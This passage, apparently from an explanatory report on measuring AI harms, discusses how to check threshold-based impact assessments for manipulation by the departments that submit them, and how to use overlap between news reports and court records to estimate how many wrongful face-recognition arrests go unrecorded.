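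If careless departments nudge their projects below the line, those projects will probably do more harm, and a difference in management will look like an effect of the expert review. Researchers can check for this by counting the projects just below and just above the line. If there were 12 below and three above, the chance of a split that lopsided without nudging would be only about 2%.

World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that Canada has also changed the questions and scoring formula since 2019. Researchers should therefore compare only projects that used the same version.

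A secret threshold would prevent steering, because companies can't aim for a number they don't know. In the 1990s, the FDA chose devices for class I partly by an undisclosed cutoff in reported injuries, but Rogers found too few types of devices near the cutoff to use this design.

### Estimating missed cases from overlap

Two incomplete lists of the same kind of incident can indicate how many cases both missed. If the lists are independent,

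total cases = (cases on list 1 × cases on list 2) / cases on both.

A feasible test would be to estimate the number of wrongful arrests that followed face recognition searches. Suppose news reports include 12 cases and court records include eight, with four on both lists. Half of the cases in the court records were also in the news, so the news probably covered about half of all cases, which implies a total of 24. The two lists contain 16 different cases, so about eight are missing from both.

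The estimate's key assumption is that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Lawsuits attract reporters, so the lists probably share more cases than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low. If independent lists would have shared only two cases, the estimated total would be 48. With so few cases, chance alone could also change the estimate a great deal.

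The large AI incident databases, such as the three that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* combined, are a poor choice for this method because they all draw on news reports. Even a perfect analysis of their overlap would mostly estimate how many cases were reported in the news, and would miss the rest.

Researchers would also have to match the entries carefully. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries in the OECD monitor about US chatbots and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and general stories, only three individual cases remained.

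*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more advanced version of the method to migrant deaths at sea. It uses several reporting systems to estimate how many incidents none of them recorded and how many people died in those incidents. It makes separate estimates for different groups of incidents. This would be useful for AI too, because a wrongful arrest for murder is more likely to make the news than one for shoplifting. But no version of the method can reliably count cases that had no chance of appearing on any list, such as an innocent person who pleads guilty without ever learning that police used face recognition.
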